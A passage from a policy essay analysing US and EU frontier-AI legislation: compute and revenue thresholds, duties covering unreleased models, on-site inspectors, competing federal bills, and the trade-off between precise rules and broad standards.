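| Duties escaped, in full sets | 20 | 10 |

Twice as many factories respond, and the total reduction in size stays the same. But each factory escapes only a quarter of the duties, so the public loses half as much compliance. With n equal steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth would take 100 steps, which would be burdensome to administer.

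Rules that tighten in stages, as American bank rules do, can also lag behind a company that grows fast. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, to more than $200 billion in assets. It passed a $100 billion threshold in 2021, but because of transition periods, its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024, and the bank failed in March 2023.

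SB 53 has two levels. The July FRONTIER Act has three, each of which requires a model above 10^26 operations:

| Level | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework and yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

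The bill applies its thresholds to these figures on the first day of every month, so a developer that delays a sale to stay below one gains about a month, compared with a year under SB 53. It also counts spending regardless of how the company records it in its accounts. But a developer reaches the two upper levels only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing would have to report incidents and, if it ever released a model, produce a transparency report, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. It would need one if meeting either threshold were enough.

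The July text also has a gap in its aggregation rule. It defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or shares a controller with it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes directly owned subsidiaries, which SB 53 plainly includes. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a company with a lot to lose might argue otherwise.

### Starting with development

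If duties begin with development, a company can't escape them by delaying release or by calling the release experimental.

US drug law once had a similar gap. Before 1962, a company could send an unapproved drug to doctors if it labelled the drug investigational. Merrell gave thalidomide, a sedative, to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed it on to about 20,000 patients, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still declining to approve it. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Congress then changed the law, and companies now have to file their plans with the FDA before they test a new drug on people. The FDA has 30 days to object and can also stop a trial that has begun. Companies can therefore no longer distribute a drug widely without review by calling it investigational. The rule also burdens university doctors, who generally have to file even if they never intend to sell anything.

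AI laws already contain mild versions of this remedy. The EU's notification duty can arise before a training run starts, and California's framework duty covers a large developer that has begun training. The FRONTIER Act's July text also covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so it is as unclear as the Illinois law about half-finished runs.

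Once the FRONTIER Act had been in force for a year, a company that newly qualified as large would have 90 days to publish its framework. With 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days and use the model for two months before the framework was due.

### Inspectors on site

An inspector who works inside a company can see what it does, no matter what the company calls the work or when it does it. Inspection from inside is the only remedy that works at least partly against every method of avoidance.

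The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site, so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. Resident inspectors can still miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years while inspectors worked there, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the pressure.

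Large banks have examiners on site as well. JPMorgan had about 65 from its main federal regulator in 2012, when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion. The examiners depended heavily on what the bank chose to show them, and a Senate investigation found that it had left the traders' portfolio out of some of its reports to the regulator.

Senator Adam Schiff of California called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. In a voluntary trial of the same idea, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and produced the best outside estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic could redact the details.

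Skilled staff are the largest cost. If five companies each release ten models a year, and a careful evaluation takes six people four weeks, the 50 evaluations take 1,200 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 26 people. If the law instead required a test of every internal version, and each release came after five of them, the work would take about 130 people. At $500,000 per person, including overheads, the yearly cost would rise from $13 million to $65 million.

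The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, proposed raising the appropriation for the federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from $15 million to $100 million a year and letting the centre pay experts more than the normal government scale. These changes would cover the evaluators in this example. But a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the July FRONTIER Act left out the money and the hiring powers, and gave most of the work to a new office.

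A rule that looks strict can also be ineffective if the evaluator is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A company would then gain by submitting its models when the evaluators were busiest.

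### Which federal bill would reach an unreleased model?

Three federal bills on frontier AI were under discussion in early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Three House members announced the SAFE AI Act the same day in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

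Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the July FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Disclosure and outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
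| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Unreleased models | Large developers' frameworks must cover internal use (July text) | Approval requirement begins at release | Tests before internal deployment |

A company that planned to use a model only for its own research would never need the release approval in the MONITOR bill. That approval is the bill's strictest control, but it comes after the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened. It would also give companies more reason not to release a model.

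The July FRONTIER Act would give officials more information about such a model but would seldom stop its use. A large developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. It would also have to report catastrophic risks from that use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if the model was above the compute threshold. The Commerce Secretary could suspend even internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that withheld one report for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

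The SAFE AI Act would cover unreleased models most directly. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft would still have to define when testing becomes internal deployment, which was hard to determine in the earlier example of the ten engineers. Evaluators working on site could at least see internal use growing.

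The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost at once. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a sixth of its previous level each year, it will fall by a factor of about 15 in that time. A developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations using less than 7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

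All three proposals also face a nearer deadline, because any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### The White House's voluntary framework

For now, the federal government relies on agreements with the companies. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.

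Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If the companies give them access, these auditors could examine unreleased models without any dispute over what counts as deployment. A voluntary arrangement can also start sooner than a statute. But companies can decline terms they don't like, and the laboratories outsiders know least about are the least likely to volunteer. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

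### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation made a narrower proposal in October that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Keeping a model in-house would not avoid this duty, because the model's use inside the company would trigger it.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, has a similar aim. It would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop their successors, and let it ask companies for their internal figures. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

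Regulators would have to choose carefully which figures companies must disclose. If they asked what share of code AI had written, companies might differ on whether to count a function that an engineer had heavily edited. A measure of research speed would be more informative, but METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely with the method. Companies would also object to publishing details that could help their rivals, so a disclosure law would probably have to keep the figures confidential.

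### The case against closing the gaps

There is little evidence so far that AI companies arrange their work to escape these laws, while the remedies are fairly certain to impose burdens. A legislature that closes every gap in advance may create extra work for many honest projects in order to stop one company from avoiding a 20-page report.

Broad triggers do the most damage to research. If the duty to file starts with development, the first filing will contain mostly guesses, like the chemist's notices about untested substances. A company with a compliance department can easily produce these, but a university group may study something else instead, and the public never learns what it would have found. The effect could be worst for safety research, which often requires deliberately training or testing models that behave badly.

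Vague standards burden careful companies more than bold ones. If the law requires "reasonable" precautions before "extensive" use, a careful company will delay useful work to be safe, while a bold one will decide that its own use isn't extensive. Vague standards also favour the largest developers, which can pay lawyers to argue about each word.

Inspectors would have access to valuable secrets, including a laboratory's algorithms and model weights. Each extra person with access gives spies another target, and government security is not always better than a company's. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. The few people qualified to inspect a frontier laboratory could also earn far more by working for it, and an inspector who hopes for a job there may not want to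 offend anyone.

Another objection is political, because an official who can stop a model on safety grounds can also threaten a company for other reasons. A company that depends on the official's approval may not dare to complain. Even if a court eventually sided with the company, its rivals would have moved ahead by then.

These objections are strongest against a system that requires approval for every internal version of a model, and much weaker against a short registration form or incident reports that cover tests. The lack of evidence that companies abuse the exemption is partly a reason to adopt these lighter rules, because officials can't find abuse if they don't know what exempt companies are doing. The risk of theft is a good reason to let inspectors examine models on the company's own computers instead of taking copies.

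Governments that act too early can lock in bad policies, while those that wait can leave the public exposed. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53. They see SB 53 as a partial answer, because it lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and leaves the government to verify it. They think California still needs stronger evaluators, fuller information on serious incidents and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Without capable evaluators, the state would have to take most of the companies' evidence on trust.

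### Precise rules or broad standards

A precise rule specifies in advance what triggers a duty, such as 10^26 operations, while a broad standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves more for officials and courts to decide afterwards. Companies can follow precise rules more easily, but they can also game them more easily.

From late 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit on its highways, only a standard that drivers go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. An officer who stopped Rudy Stanko at 85 miles an hour on a clear, dry road couldn't say what speed would have been legal. The state's Supreme Court struck down the standard in 1998 because drivers could not know what it required, and Montana brought back a numerical limit the next year. A numerical limit works better than a standard here because millions of drivers make the same decision every day, and a driver who slows to just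 under the limit has done what the state wanted.

American accounting shows the opposite. Under an old rule of thumb, a company could often keep a separate entity's debts off its own balance sheet if outsiders had put up at least 3% of the entity's money. The energy company Enron built hundreds of these entities, and in some, outsiders had supplied barely 3%, or less. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the accounting standards board based the test on which company would bear most of the entity's losses or receive most of its gains. The new test takes more judgement, but a company can't pass it just by finding an investor for the last fraction of a percent.

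In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that the choice between precise rules and standards depends mainly on how often the law applies. Precise rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply. If a precise rule costs $2 million more to write and saves $40,000 in each case, it pays for itself after 50 cases. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies, and better algorithms can make a compute threshold outdated in little more than a year, so a detailed rule might need rewriting before it has applied to 50 cases.

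Some supporters of the July FRONTIER Act made the same point in *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expected licensed verifiers to adapt in a way that static rules can't. They may be right, but verifiers competing for AI companies' business could try to win it by being lenient. The July bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry and by letting the government revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods have become obsolete.

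A law can use fixed rules for some duties and standards for others. Companies should be able to look up when they must notify a regulator, so a number and a date work well. The precautions for a hacking test depend heavily on the model and its environment, so a standard works better than a list written years earlier. Article 51 of the EU AI Act combines both approaches, with a compute threshold for ordinary cases and a power to designate models that the threshold misses.

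Regulators can make a standard less uncertain by answering companies' questions in advance, but a court may not follow those answers. In the dispute over xAI's turbines, a federal judge refused to follow the answer Mississippi had given the company in a letter. An AI statute could protect a company from fines while it relied on such an answer, provided that the company had fully described its plans and the regulator could change the answer for the future.
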